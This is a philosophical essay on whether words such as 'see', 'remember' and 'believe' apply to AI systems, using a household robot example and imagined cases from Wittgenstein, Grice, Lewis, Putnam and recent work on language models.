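# Criteria for Perception, Memory and Belief in AI Systems, and the Imagined Cases Used to Test Them

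## Criteria, imagined cases and the parts of an AI system

People attribute perception, memory and belief to one another all the time, mostly without asking what the words require, and they now attribute them to machines too. Suppose a household robot tidies a flat in the morning, and in the afternoon its owner cannot find her keys. Did the robot see the keys? Does it remember where they are? Does it believe they are in the drawer? Two people could agree about every detail of the robot's camera, software and behaviour and still answer differently, because they disagree about what seeing, remembering and believing involve. Philosophers were working on that disagreement long before robots existed. Their main tool has been the imagined case, in which they describe a situation, often one that could never arise, and ask whether a word such as "remember" applies.

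### Criteria and signs

Some facts about the robot bear on what "see" means, while others only tend to accompany seeing. The distinction goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to his Cambridge students in the 1930s. He observed that when someone asks "How do you know that so-and-so is the case?", some answers give a criterion and others give a symptom. His example is angina, by which he meant a throat infection. If medicine defines angina as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus, a doctor who reports finding the bacillus has given the criterion. A doctor who reports an inflamed throat has given a symptom, which experience has shown to accompany the disease. "Anyone with this bacillus has angina" more or less restates the definition, while "anyone with an inflamed throat has angina" is a hypothesis that could turn out to be false.

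A criterion is a condition that is part of what a word means, so meeting it counts towards the word's applying. A sign, or "symptom", just happens to go with the thing. If a green light on a robot's head comes on whenever its camera is working, the light is a sign that the robot can see, but it isn't part of what seeing is. Steering round a sofa is a better candidate for a criterion of seeing.

Wittgenstein's other example, toothache, is closer to the mind. People learn to say that someone has toothache partly by having certain behaviour pointed out to them, such as holding one's cheek. If somebody then notices that a red patch appears on the cheek whenever people behave like this, the patch becomes useful evidence of toothache, but only because of its observed connection with the behaviour. If we are asked why holding one's cheek should be evidence of toothache, we soon run out of explanations,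 and he thought that we had then reached a convention. He did not think the distinction between criteria and symptoms was sharp in practice. Doctors use the names of diseases without ever deciding which phenomena are criteria and which are symptoms, and he saw no great harm in that. The use of "remember" may well be equally unsettled.

Wright (1984) later questioned this idea in *Second Thoughts about Criteria*, which sets out five features that interpreters usually give to criteria. A thing typically has several criteria, and they are open to public view. Meeting them is necessarily good evidence, which is how they fix a word's meaning. Recognising that something meets them can give knowledge that withstands sceptical doubt. Further information can always override them. Wright doubted that this last feature fits with the claims about knowledge and meaning. If later information can overturn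 the claim that someone is in pain, then meeting the criteria for pain is different from being in pain, and we need some reason to treat the criteria as a good guide to pain. Replying that this is our convention doesn't provide one. People could adopt the convention that snowdrops by the end of January justify saying that March will be dry, but it would hardly differ from a superstition. Wright argued that asserting something always involves an expectation about what will come to light afterwards. An owner who hears that the robot remembers where the keys are will send it to fetch them, and will feel misled if it goes to the oven.

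Hertzberg writes in *Wittgenstein on Criteria and Practices* that Wittgenstein's commentators paid less attention to criteria from the early 1980s. A modest version of the notion is still useful despite Wright's doubts. On this version, a word can have several criteria, and meeting one of them counts in favour of applying the word but doesn't guarantee that it applies. This version need not promise an answer to the sceptic. It also need not assume at the start that criteria are public, since some of the conditions that philosophers have proposed for seeing and remembering concern causes hidden inside the head or the machine.

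### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Philosophers have often hoped for something stricter than a loose set of criteria. A necessary condition is one that a thing must meet for a word to apply, and a sufficient condition is enough by itself for the word to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* uses the traditional definition of a Cockney, someone born within the sound of Bow Bells, the bells of a London church. Being born there is both necessary and sufficient, because everyone born there is a Cockney and nobody else is. The article also gives an example about memory. If memory is a capacity for keeping track of one's own past, Penelope can remember giving a lecture only if she gave it. Giving the lecture is therefore necessary for remembering it, but not sufficient, since she may have forgotten.

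A criterion in the modest sense need not be necessary or sufficient. Giving the right answer about the keys counts towards the robot's remembering where they are. But a robot with a broken speaker might remember and say nothing, and a robot that replied "in the drawer" to every question could be right about the keys only by luck. Many everyday words may have only a family of such conditions, and the encyclopedia article, following Wittgenstein, advises caution about expecting a complete specification of what they mean.

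A condition can also be sufficient for a word to apply without being part of the word's meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a related point with the sentence "If Lambert was present, it was a good seminar." This might be true because Lambert's contributions make any seminar good. It might also be true because Lambert, who says little, has a knack for picking good seminars, in which case his presence is a reason for thinking the seminar was good but no part of why it was. The green light could likewise be only evidence that a robot can see. If the manufacturer wired every light to a working camera, "if the light is on, the robot can see" might never fail, and no survey of the manufacturer's robots would show that the light is not part of what "see" means. Showing that requires imagining (or building) a robot with a working camera and no light.

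### Testing a condition against cases

Philosophers call the general technique the method of cases, and the attempt to state what a concept requires by means of it conceptual analysis. As a procedure it goes like this:

1. Propose a condition as necessary, or as sufficient, for the word to apply.
2. Describe a case. To test whether the condition is necessary, describe something that fails it but otherwise looks like a good example. To test whether it is sufficient, describe something that meets it but otherwise looks like a bad one.
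3. Ask for a verdict: does the word apply here?
4. If the verdict conflicts with the condition, revise the condition or reject the verdict.

The definition of lying shows how an imagined case can test a criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) quotes a dictionary definition, "to make a false statement with the intention to deceive", which requires the statement to be false. The test case comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. Pablo Ibbieta, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, wants to mislead his guards about where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. He believes that Gris is with his cousins, so he tells the guards that Gris is in the cemetery. By chance Gris is there, and the guards arrest him. The case tests whether a true statement can be a lie if the speaker believes it is false and means to deceive.

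Ibbieta's statement was true, but Marsili's *Lying and Insincerity* cites studies which found that ordinary speakers tend to count such statements as lies. The usual response is to revise the falsity condition so that the speaker need only believe the statement is false. Some philosophers, however, have felt that a statement that turns out to be true cannot be a lie. On that view, the definition should still require falsity, and ordinary speakers are wrong about Ibbieta.

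Saying something one believes to be false is not sufficient for lying. Marsili describes a speaker who sarcastically remarks on the lovely day while it is pouring with rain. She believes that what she says is false, but she is not lying. One way to exclude her is to add that a liar must intend to deceive. But a defendant who denies in court what a video has just shown everyone he did seems to be lying, even though he expects nobody to believe him. A growing number of such cases has led several philosophers to drop the intention to deceive and require instead that the speaker genuinely assert the statement, taking responsibility for its truth. Others have tried to show that these cases are not real counterexamples.

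The exercise may also end without a sharp line. A speaker who leans slightly towards thinking his statement false is less clearly lying than one who is certain it is false, and any exact threshold between them looks arbitrary. Perhaps lying comes in degrees. Wittgenstein saw no defect in words without sharp boundaries, and remarked that the light from his reading lamp was real even though it had no sharp boundary either.

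Edouard Machery, summarising his own book in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* on The Brains Blog, thinks that verdicts on cases are everyday judgements, no different in kind from those people make about a newspaper story, though he also thinks the method of cases is indefensible. He points out that a case can be used to learn about a concept or about the thing itself, so the verdict on Ibbieta might be evidence about the word "lie" or about lying. He also separates the details of a case that bear on the issue from those that do not. The mismatch between what Ibbieta believed and what was true bears on whether he lied, while the cemetery and the war do not. It is often harder to tell which details are relevant when the case is about an imagined robot.

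Maynes (2021), in *The Method(s) of Cases*, argues that verdicts carry different weights in different arguments. Sometimes a verdict is so secure that one case refutes a definition. The philosopher Ned Block gives his verdict less weight. He imagines the citizens of China together carrying out all the functional steps of one human mind, and finds it absurd that this system should feel pain. But he counts the absurdity against a theory only if there is no independent reason to accept the conclusion and no way to explain the absurdity away. In other arguments, a widely shared verdict has even less weight and may only settle who has the burden of proof. The weaker uses look like the better model for verdicts about machines, since hardly anyone has settled habits of applying "remember" to something that can run in a thousand copies at once.

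### The parts of an AI system

Suppose the robot runs on a language model, a neural network trained to predict text and usually trained further to converse or act. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain the basic design in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. The network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a number called its weight. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token becomes a list of numbers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token's numbers with information from the other tokens, according to their relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can update the numbers for "it" to reflect that "it" refers to the class. The network outputs a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

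During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to improve the predictions on a body of text that often contains trillions of words. Developers then train the model on examples of good responses and on people's rankings of its output. After that, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

The contents of the context window, the text and other input a model can use while producing its output, vary from one conversation to the next. The window's size is limited, so when a task outgrows it, the software must drop or summarise earlier material. Anything it drops entirely has no further direct effect on the output. Many systems therefore have an external store, a database outside the model. The software searches the store on demand and copies what it finds into the context window, where the model can use it like any other text.

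A multimodal model takes images, sound or video as well as text. For images, a common design uses an image encoder, a network that divides a picture into small patches and turns them into lists of numbers, sometimes losing fine detail. The language model can then process these lists alongside its tokens.

An instance of the model is one running conversation or task. A company can run many thousands of instances on the same weights at once, each with its own context window. Information from one instance reaches another only if the software passes it on, for example through a shared data store.

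An agent, as Millière and Buckner describe it, connects a language model to external tools, databases and other software. Some of the model's outputs are commands, such as a web search or a line of code. The surrounding software carries them out and adds the results to the model's context window, and the cycle repeats. In a robot, some of the tools are motors, and the results include new camera images.

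At 9:04 in the morning, the robot's camera might pick up the owner's keys in an open drawer. The encoder converts the picture, the model outputs the note "keys in hall drawer", and the software saves the note in the store. By noon, the picture and the note have both dropped out of the context window. At three, the owner asks where her keys are. The software searches the store and copies the note back into the window, and the robot says "In the hall drawer." The weights, which have not changed all day, encode a good deal about keys and drawers in general but nothing about these keys.

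### Meaning, fact and consciousness

Someone may know all this and still ask whether the robot remembers where the keys are. They could be asking what "remember" means, whether this robot meets the conditions for remembering, or whether it is conscious. People easily shift from one of these questions to another.

Inspecting the robot will not show what "remember" means. Millière and Buckner note that authors from different disciplines use words like "reasoning" and "understanding" in different ways, and so risk misunderstanding one another. People can also mistake a new use of a word for a discovery. Wittgenstein imagined people who find it practical to call painless tooth decay "unconscious toothache". The new expression is acceptable, but it may lead them to think that someone has made a stupendous discovery, or to wonder how unconscious toothache is possible. An engineer who labels the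 robot's store "memory" has likewise picked a convenient name, which does not settle whether the robot remembers anything.

Testing whether a system meets the conditions sometimes requires evidence from inside it. Millière and Buckner show how this can work for representation. A representation is an internal state that carries information about something, that the system uses as such, and that can be wrong. For example, a language model might represent whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Researchers test whether the information is present by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from the model's internal activity. They test whether the model uses the information by removing it and checking whether verbs stop agreeing with their subjects. They can also test for error when the model gives a singular subject a plural verb. If the probe reads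 "plural", and shifting the internal state towards "singular" corrects the verb, there is some evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject. This interpretation still depends on a theory of what the state is supposed to keep track of, which the experiment does not supply.

Whether a system is conscious seems to be a separate question from whether it perceives, remembers or believes. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious, and they hold that a system could have some limited form of agency without being conscious. Similarly, a robot could perhaps remember where the keys are without having any experiences, unless experience is one of the conditions for remembering. Someone might say that nothing can see a set of keys unless the keys look some way to it. If that is right,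 a robot without experiences does not see the keys, however well its camera works. But this is a claim about the meaning of "see", and it needs testing against cases like any other proposed condition.

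## Whether ordinary words for the mind apply to machines

Asking whether the robot meets the conditions for seeing or remembering assumes that a machine is the kind of thing that could meet them. Some philosophers deny that it is, and don't think they need to inspect any particular machine first. Others say that everyday talk about chatbots already shows that the words apply. A third view is that our present use of the words leaves the question open, so somebody has to decide it.

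### Words for living creatures

In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein remarks that only of a living human being, and of what behaves like one, can we say that it sees or is blind, hears or is deaf. A stone cannot see, but it isn't blind either, because neither word applies to it. Later in the book, Wittgenstein considers the objection that a machine surely cannot think, and says that this is not an empirical statement. We say only of human beings and what is like them that they think, although he adds that we also say it of dolls and spirits.

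As an argument against machine minds, this might run:

1. People learn words such as "see" from what living human beings do when they look at things, reach for them or bump into them in the dark.
2. So the words make sense only when we say them of living human beings or of things that behave like them.
3. Machines do not behave like living human beings.
4. So it makes no sense to say that a machine sees, or that it is blind.

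The second premise comes from Wittgenstein's remark. The third is an observation about machines and can go out of date. The household robot steers round the sofa and turns its camera towards a noise. If someone drops a coat over the lens, it gropes about, and a visitor who says "it can't see, take the coat off" uses "see" much as she would of a child with a hat over his eyes. A chatbot is harder to classify because it talks like a human being but never looks at or reaches for anything, and Wittgenstein doesn't say how much likeness is enough.

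In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker use the same remark to object to scientists' common practice of writing that the brain believes or remembers something. They argue that the criteria for believing and remembering are things a whole animal does, such as hesitating or answering questions. A brain does neither, so on their view it makes no sense to say that a brain remembers, or that it forgets. The brain enables the animal to remember, as an engine enables a car to overtake.

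This objection has no force against a robot that acts as a whole. We can say that the robot looks in the drawer and tells the owner what is there without saying that its camera saw the keys or that its database remembers them. The objection does apply to some engineers' talk about components. If it is sound, an image encoder whose output encodes the keys helps the robot to see but does not itself see. The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that brains and their parts behave enough like people to justify an adjusted use of the psychological words.

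To exclude the whole robot, Bennett and Hacker would need a further premise, perhaps that only living creatures can think or perceive. Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, reports an argument of this kind that the philosopher Paul Ziff had used in conversation. It concerns Oscar, an imagined robot described by the same psychological laws as a human being, although the two may have nothing physical in common. Ziff argued that Oscar cannot be conscious unless he is alive, and that we judge whether something is alive by its structure. If a thing grows in the garden like a flower but turns out to contain gears and vacuum tubes, we call it a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant. Ziff concluded that Oscar is neither alive nor conscious, because he is a mechanism too.

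Putnam replied that plants are a special case. They do very little, so structure counts most when we ask whether they are alive. When something acts like an animal, the organisation of its behaviour also counts, and the two criteria can conflict. He also imagined two artificial people with the same psychology, one made of soft, protoplasm-like material and the other of hardware. Ziff's account might require us to call the first conscious and the second a mere machine, but Putnam did not believe that the meaning of "alive" forces us to do so. A thinking robot is also not a contradiction like a married bachelor, since readers of science fiction imagine thinking robots without difficulty. This doesn't show that Oscar thinks, but it makes it hard to maintain that the meanings of the words rule him out.

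### From answering to believing

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend, tentatively, the opposite extreme. They hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with human beings. They start from what users can see for themselves when they talk to it, and their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. ChatGPT understands and answers our questions.
2. Whatever reliably and correctly answers a variety of questions on a topic knows things about it, and whatever knows things believes them. Answering is also an action, and whatever acts has intentions and goals.
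3. So ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

They support the first premise with what people do when challenged. Someone who says that her refrigerator is angry with her will take it back if asked whether refrigerators can be angry, but someone who says that ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London will say that it did and describe the directions. They conclude that the second speaker isn't speaking loosely.

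I think the trouble starts with the word "answer".

A museum visitor might say that a leaflet answered her question about opening hours. If asked whether a leaflet can really answer questions, she may well say yes, because the hours are on the back. She isn't speaking loosely, yet nobody would conclude that the leaflet believes the museum opens at ten. The first premise is plainly true in this undemanding sense of "answer", but nothing about belief follows from it. If answering is taken to involve belief, users cannot simply see that ChatGPT answers them.

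Cappelen and Dever could reply that a leaflet doesn't answer a variety of questions, but a pocket calculator does, at least in arithmetic. They might then appeal to flexibility, as they do when they set aside ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that produced canned replies by simple rules. A language model can answer a follow-up question, correct itself and use its answer to make a plan. These abilities are a better reason to attribute belief than the answer alone, but the case then depends on what belief requires, a question the argument was supposed to let us postpone.

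They also stress that the links in the second premise are evidence, not definitions. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, the mere possibility that he is innocent doesn't make us less confident that he is the killer. Likewise, they say, Block's imagined China cannot refute them just by showing that something could function like a mind without being one. A critic would have to identify what that system lacks and show that language models lack it too.

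This is a fair demand, but evidence of this sort depends on where people gathered it. In human beings, correct answers go with beliefs, and nearly all our experience of conversation is with human beings. Cappelen and Dever put our reliability at telling things with minds from things without at well over 99 per cent, and ask how often anyone mistakes a refrigerator for a thinker. But refrigerators are easy to classify, and a good record with them and with people is little evidence of how well we would judge fluent machines, which resemble people in the respect we normally go by. In a footnote they concede that if we detect minds by detecting people, the skill need not carry over to nonhuman minds. They doubt that we do it that way, partly because readers attribute thoughts to very strange creatures in fiction, but a story's author has usually told the reader that the creature has a mind.

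*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphising assumptions. It also agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional philosophical views have such assumptions built in, so neither users nor theorists are entirely neutral.

Cappelen and Dever object that if someone grants that the chatbot Claude answered "Madrid" but denies that it knows the capital of Spain, the correct answer looks like a fluke. But Claude's training included a great deal of text that names Madrid as the capital, which explains the answer and predicts others like it. This explanation doesn't show that Claude lacks knowledge, since schooling explains a pupil's answers too. It shows only that someone can deny that Claude knows the answer without attributing the answer to luck.

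Many critics propose some condition for having a mind and say that language models fail it. One of Cappelen and Dever's replies is to look for humans who fail it too. For example, if the condition is a shared "form of life", they point out that some people cannot or will not live as the majority do, but still think and speak. This reply works against any single condition said to be necessary. It doesn't show that something could lack all of the conditions at once and still think, which is what matters if words for the mind have a family of criteria.

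### When usage runs out

Friedrich Waismann, a member of the Vienna Circle, gave a reason to expect that ordinary usage won't settle the question. In *Verifiability* (1945), he asks what we should say if a creature that looked like a cat grew to a gigantic size or came back to life after dying. Our rules for using "cat" don't determine whether it would still be one, because nobody made them with such cases in mind. Waismann called this the open texture of a concept. It differs from vagueness, which we can remedy by making the rules more precise, because however many rules we add, a case may still arise that they don't cover.

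The word "remember" came into use among creatures that have one body each and cannot be copied. A system that runs in a thousand copies, and whose notes an engineer can edit, seems to raise the same problem as Waismann's imagined cat that grows to a gigantic size. In both cases, the ordinary use of the word doesn't settle whether it applies.

Putnam reached a similar conclusion about consciousness, a word he used to cover thoughts and attitudes as well as feelings. He imagined a community of robots like Oscar who know nothing about how they work. They say that things "look red" whenever an internal switch is on. Once they discover the switch, their philosophers argue about whether seeing red is the same as having the switch on. The robots later build machines of their own, which Putnam calls ROBOTS, and a robot philosopher wonders whether ROBOTS really have sensations or only seem to.

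Putnam thinks that we can see, from outside, that the robot philosopher has no further fact to find. The philosopher knows the physical construction and the psychology of the ROBOTS, and there is no reason to suppose that they have or lack a further property hidden from him. Putnam claims that we are in exactly the same position with Oscar, so whether Oscar is conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". We can treat robots like him as fellow members of our linguistic community or as machines, and until we choose, the statement that they are conscious is neither true nor false. Putnam himself would have called them conscious, since he thought that discriminating between hard and soft bodies was as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

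We can easily accept that the robot philosopher is missing nothing if we already think of a robot's "sensation" as whatever internal state does a certain job. People who think their own sensations are more than that will not agree that they stand to Oscar as he stands to a ROBOT. Putnam can point out that Oscar would say the same about himself, so their conviction proves nothing, though it could still be correct.

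The argument looks more persuasive for "remember" and "believe", because we are less tempted to think they require a hidden extra ingredient. But Putnam stipulated that Oscar's psychology matches ours, so we know all the psychological facts about Oscar and only have to decide whether the words apply. We don't know all these facts about any real machine. For example, we don't yet know whether the household robot changes what it says if its owner moves the keys while it is watching, or whether it acts on the new location without being asked. Deciding whether the words apply before finding this out would be premature.

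In his published comments on Putnam's paper, Rogers Albritton thought Putnam "too ready to give robots the vote". He questioned whether the idea of a robot with our psychology was as clear as Putnam supposed. He also suspected that, faced with a robot that talked incessantly, we might "helplessly" accept it as one of us, whatever that amounted to. If so, "decision" may be the wrong word for how we would come to accept it. The everyday talk that Cappelen and Dever collected could be a sign that usage is already changing without anyone weighing the reasons.

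### What a decision could get wrong

If the existing rules for using a word don't cover a new case, it may seem that no decision about whether to apply the word could be mistaken. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that whether a computer can think is no more interesting than whether a submarine can swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but don't normally say that submarines swim, and nobody learns anything about air or water from this difference.

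"Remember" implies more than "swim" does. Suppose the robot's makers decide that its store counts as memory and advertise a robot that remembers. The store contains the note "keys in hall drawer" but no record of where the note came from. An owner who learned the word from its use with people may expect the robot to be able to tell her whether it saw the keys itself or heard about them from her son, which it can't. The makers have used the word in an acceptable way, but they have encouraged her to rely on the robot for something it can't do. And if there is a fact about whether Oscar can suffer, deciding to treat him as a machine could be a much more serious mistake.

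One way round the difficulty is to leave the ordinary word alone and define a wider one. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, takes this course with propositional attitudes, which are attitudes such as belief and desire towards something that could be true or false, for instance that it is hot outside. His aim is practical. He wants methods for logging what an AI system takes to be the case and what it is trying to bring about, because it makes a great difference whether a system represents a war as something that has happened or as a goal. For this he proposes "generalised propositional attitudes", which need not involve a mind or have the structure of a sentence. A mouse's map-like representation of places could count. So could the states of a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. (The computer scientist John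 McCarthy had gone further and ascribed beliefs to thermostats, and Schwitzgebel's belief* is another widened notion, which leaves consciousness open.)

The wider concept is useful, but it doesn't settle the owner's question. If even a thermostat has generalised attitudes, learning that the robot has one about her keys tells her very little about what else to expect from it. Chalmers recognises that whether AI systems have genuine beliefs is a separate project. He thinks there are several notions close to "belief", and that disputes over which of them is really belief are at least partly verbal. Which systems have the states that each notion picks out can still be a substantive question. The danger is that someone will show that a system has a generalised belief and then report that it has a belief, much as Wittgenstein's dental patients might take "unconscious toothache" for a discovery.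 *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recommends a stricter policy, reserving "belief", "desire" and "intention" for carefully specified functional roles. Either policy is safe as long as people say which role they mean.

### Where the disputants stand

Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, sorts current views by their answers to two questions: whether AI systems have any mental states, and whether it is appropriate for users to attribute such states to them. On the "mindless machines" view, the answer to both is no. On the "mere roleplayers" view, AI systems have no mental states, but users may appropriately attribute them, as we do with a character in a play. On the third view, language models are "minimal cognitive agents", which may really have beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. Shevlin sets aside consciousness and the question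 of what gives a state its content, so the case for the third view depends on how those issues are resolved.

Defenders of the first view often argue that a language model is "just" a statistical algorithm that predicts text. Shevlin replies that we can describe almost any complex information-processing system at several levels. For example, we can explain how people detect temperature by saying what the capacity is for, how the body compares signals from warm and cold sensors, or which nerves carry those signals, and none of these explanations rules out the others. Millière and Buckner describe a related mistake, the "redescription fallacy", of inferring that because developers trained a model to predict the next token, predicting tokens is all it does. These replies seem right, but they don't answer the argument from Wittgenstein, which doesn't depend on the mechanism.

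Cappelen and Dever go well beyond minimal agents. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) is closer to Shevlin's third view, concluding that a wide range of theories of belief and desire imply that language agents can have both. Shevlin himself treats belief as a promising candidate because the concept is "shallow", meaning that whether it applies depends fairly little on how a system works inside. Other concepts, such as mental imagery, are "deep". People with aphantasia report little or no mental imagery, yet they can accurately do tasks that involve rotating an object in their heads. We say that they do these tasks without imagery, not that they have a different kind of it, so the concept must require more than success at the task.

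Shevlin distinguishes language models from chess computers to answer the worry that a concept of belief wide enough to include language models would include chess computers too. A chess computer's "beliefs" concern only the game, while a language model's belief-like states cover almost every subject and can combine to guide action. Many of these states last no longer than the context window, and they seem to lack the feelings that go with some human convictions. But human beliefs also vary, from a religious conviction that may shape a whole life to a passing, unimportant belief about where one left one's glasses. Shevlin therefore suggests placing beliefs along several dimensions, such as responsiveness to evidence and emotional weight, instead of asking for a yes or no answer. The robot's state concerning the keys would be closer to the belief about the glasses than to the religious conviction.

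The distinction between deep and shallow concepts applies differently to different words. Vertebrates and insects detect light with different kinds of receptor cell, but we say that both see, so "see" is shallow at least in that respect. Episodic memory is harder to classify, because people often take the experience of remembering to be part of its definition. Researchers who study scrub jays use the term "episodic-like" memory to describe what the birds can do without settling whether they relive anything.

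## Perception as causal dependence on what is seen

A person can have an accurate visual experience of what is in front of him without seeing it. Grice (1961), in *The Causal Theory of Perception*, imagines a man to whom it looks as if there is a clock on the shelf. There really is a clock there, in plain view, but an expert is stimulating the man's brain to give him this impression. If somebody removed the clock or moved it along the shelf, things would look the same to him. Grice thought we would say that the man does not see the clock, because it plays no part in producing his impression. Researchers have since tested this kind of verdict in surveys.

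In his other case, which needs no special apparatus, it looks to someone as if there is a pillar some way off, and there is a pillar exactly there. But a mirror she doesn't know about stands in front of it and reflects a similar pillar that stands elsewhere. She sees the reflected pillar, not the one behind the mirror.

Both verdicts support the view that to see a thing, one must have a visual impression that the thing helps to cause. Grice took this causal condition to be part of what "see" means, so it is a proposed criterion for seeing and not just an empirical finding about eyes. He did not require the impression to be accurate, since we can see things through distorting spectacles that make them unrecognisable.

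But something can help cause a visual impression without being seen. The sun and our own eyes, for example, help cause most of our visual impressions. The philosopher H. H. Price had suggested counting only causes that affect some of a person's impressions but not others, which excludes the sun and the eyes. Grice replied by imagining a dark night on which a separate hidden torch lights each of several objects. Tampering with one torch changes how one object looks, but the viewer need not see any of the torches.

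Grice's own solution was to identify the right kind of causation by example and let specialists fill in the details. A seen object must cause the impression in the same kind of way that my hand, when I look at it in good light, makes it look to me as if there is a hand before me. He thought that if we were unsure whether a creature with peculiar sense organs could see, we might well want a specialist to compare its organs with the human eye. This helps less with the household robot, because a camera and an image encoder resemble an eye and an optic nerve in some respects and differ in others, and Grice doesn't say which resemblances count.

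### Accidental matches

Lewis (1980), in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, begins with the condition that someone sees if and only if the scene before her eyes causes a visual experience that matches it. The content of an experience is roughly the content of the belief it tends to produce, and the experience matches the scene to the extent that this content is correct. Lewis knew of no counterexamples in ordinary life, so he looked for them in extraordinary circumstances.

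In one case, a wizard casts a spell that makes the man in front of him hallucinate at random, and by chance the man hallucinates a wizard casting a spell. In another, a blind woman has electrodes in her brain and a light meter on her head. Whenever the scene in front of her is bright enough, the meter switches on the electrodes, which give her an experience of a particular landscape. One day she happens to be facing a landscape like that in good light. In both cases the scene causes a matching experience, so both people meet the simple condition for seeing, but neither of them sees. Philosophers call these deviant causal chains, because the right sort of cause produces the right sort of effect in the wrong way.

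We could exclude these cases by requiring the normal process, in which light forms an image on the retina and a signal travels up the optic nerve. Lewis objected that this would exclude too much. He described a prosthetic eye made of a miniature television camera on the head, a computer, and electrodes in the brain that produce experiences matching the scene. "When prosthetic eyes are perfected, the blind will see", he wrote. Similarly, if we discovered that a few people's visual systems had always worked on different principles from everyone else's, we would not conclude that those people were blind.

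Lewis admitted that some prosthetic eyes are more convincing than others, such as one whose computer is inside the body rather than in another room and communicating by radio. But he suspected that such features impress us only because they make the device more like a natural eye, and he saw no reason for that to matter once we no longer require the normal process. Someone might still insist that prosthetic vision is not "strictly speaking" seeing. Lewis conceded that usage might be unsettled here, in which case each side could settle it as it liked.

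How often the process works does not make the difference either. A prosthetic eye with a loose wire might work for only a moment, and its owner would see for that moment. Hallucinations that matched the scene by luck could go on for years without becoming sight.

### Lewis's condition

The woman with the light meter cannot tell one scene from another. If she had been facing an equally bright harbour, she would still have had an experience of the landscape. Her experience lacks the right counterfactual dependence on the scene, meaning that it would not have differed in the right way if the scene had been different.

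Lewis therefore proposed that when a scene causes a matching experience, the person sees if this happens "as part of a suitable pattern of counterfactual dependence", and does not see if there is no such pattern. To spell out "suitable", he imagined a large class of alternative scenes that might have been before the person's eyes. We divide this class into many subclasses, which do not overlap and which together include every scene in it. The pattern is suitable if:

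1. any scene in the large class would cause an experience that closely matches it; and
2. any two scenes from different subclasses would cause different experiences.

Lewis included the second requirement because an experience with very little content can match many scenes. Any pitch-dark scene would cause an accurate experience of darkness, but the experience would be the same every time, and he thought of seeing as a capacity to discriminate.

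A person can see even if the dependence has gaps. Lewis imagined someone who has to do business with Martians but can't stand the sight of them, so he arranges to be hypnotised to see any Martian as a black cat. When there are no Martians around, he sees perfectly well. The condition also comes in degrees, since the class of scenes can be larger or smaller, the subclasses more or less numerous, and the match between scene and experience more or less close. Lewis expected borderline cases, such as partial blindness or a crude prosthetic eye.

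The experience must also depend causally on the scene. Suppose a man is hallucinating at random while a computer monitors his brain, predicts each hallucination and projects a matching picture onto a screen in front of him. His experience matches the picture, but he doesn't see the picture, because his earlier brain states cause both.

### The Censor

Lewis also described a case that he found hard. A woman's eyes are working normally, and the scene before them causes a matching experience in the usual way. But a censor is standing by to make sure that she has exactly this experience. If the scene were different, the censor would cause the same experience by other means. Because the actual scene already causes it, the censor does nothing.

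The woman's experience would have been the same whatever the scene, so on Lewis's proposal she does not see. One might object that the censor never does anything, and that if it had stayed idle while the scene changed, her experience would have changed too. Lewis replied that the censor's idleness is itself one of the causes of her experience, and that we have no good reason to hold it fixed when we ask what would have happened with a different scene. He found it decisive that she cannot tell scenes apart by sight. Her experience matches the scene by lucky accident, as in the wizard case.

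Two years later, Le Catt (1982), in *Censored Vision*, replied in the same journal that this is a clear case of seeing, and that most of the people he had consulted agreed. (Bruce Le Catt was a pseudonym of Lewis's.) Le Catt looked at the stages between the scene and the experience, supposing that the censor checks the incoming signal early and could intervene only late. At a stage between those two points, perhaps halfway along the optic nerve, the signal would have been a harbour signal if a harbour had been in front of the woman. And if the signal at that stage had been a harbour signal, she would have had an experience of a harbour.

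It doesn't follow that she would have had an experience of a harbour if one had been in front of her, because the censor would have noticed the harbour and intervened. When we suppose instead that only the later signal had been different, we leave everything before it unchanged, including the censor's earlier check, which found nothing wrong. So each step depends on the one before, although the last does not depend on the first. Le Catt called this stepwise dependence and amended the proposal to say that either it or dependence of the last step on the first is enough for seeing. Neither kind of dependence is present in the cases of the wizard and the light meter.

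The amendment requires the censor to be separate from the mechanism that carries the signal. Le Catt thought that if the censor is built into that mechanism, neither intuition nor the amended condition clearly implies that the woman sees.

Lewis's original verdict and Le Catt's seem to answer different practical questions. Le Catt's is the better answer to how the woman came by this particular experience, since she got it through her eyes. But we can rely on what she tells us about the scene only if she has the capacity to discriminate that Lewis had in mind, and she doesn't.

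### The robot's camera

Under Lewis's condition, having a camera instead of eyes is no reason to deny that the household robot sees, since the prosthetic eye has a camera too. But the prosthetic eye's electrodes give a human being a visual experience, while the robot's image encoder gives a language model lists of numbers. Lewis left open whether someone could see without visual experience if something else did the same job. We can leave that open too for now, and ask whether the robot's reports depend on the scene in the way he required visual experience to.

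At 9:04 the robot correctly noted that the keys were in the hall drawer. Would it have written "keys on hook" if they had been on the hook?

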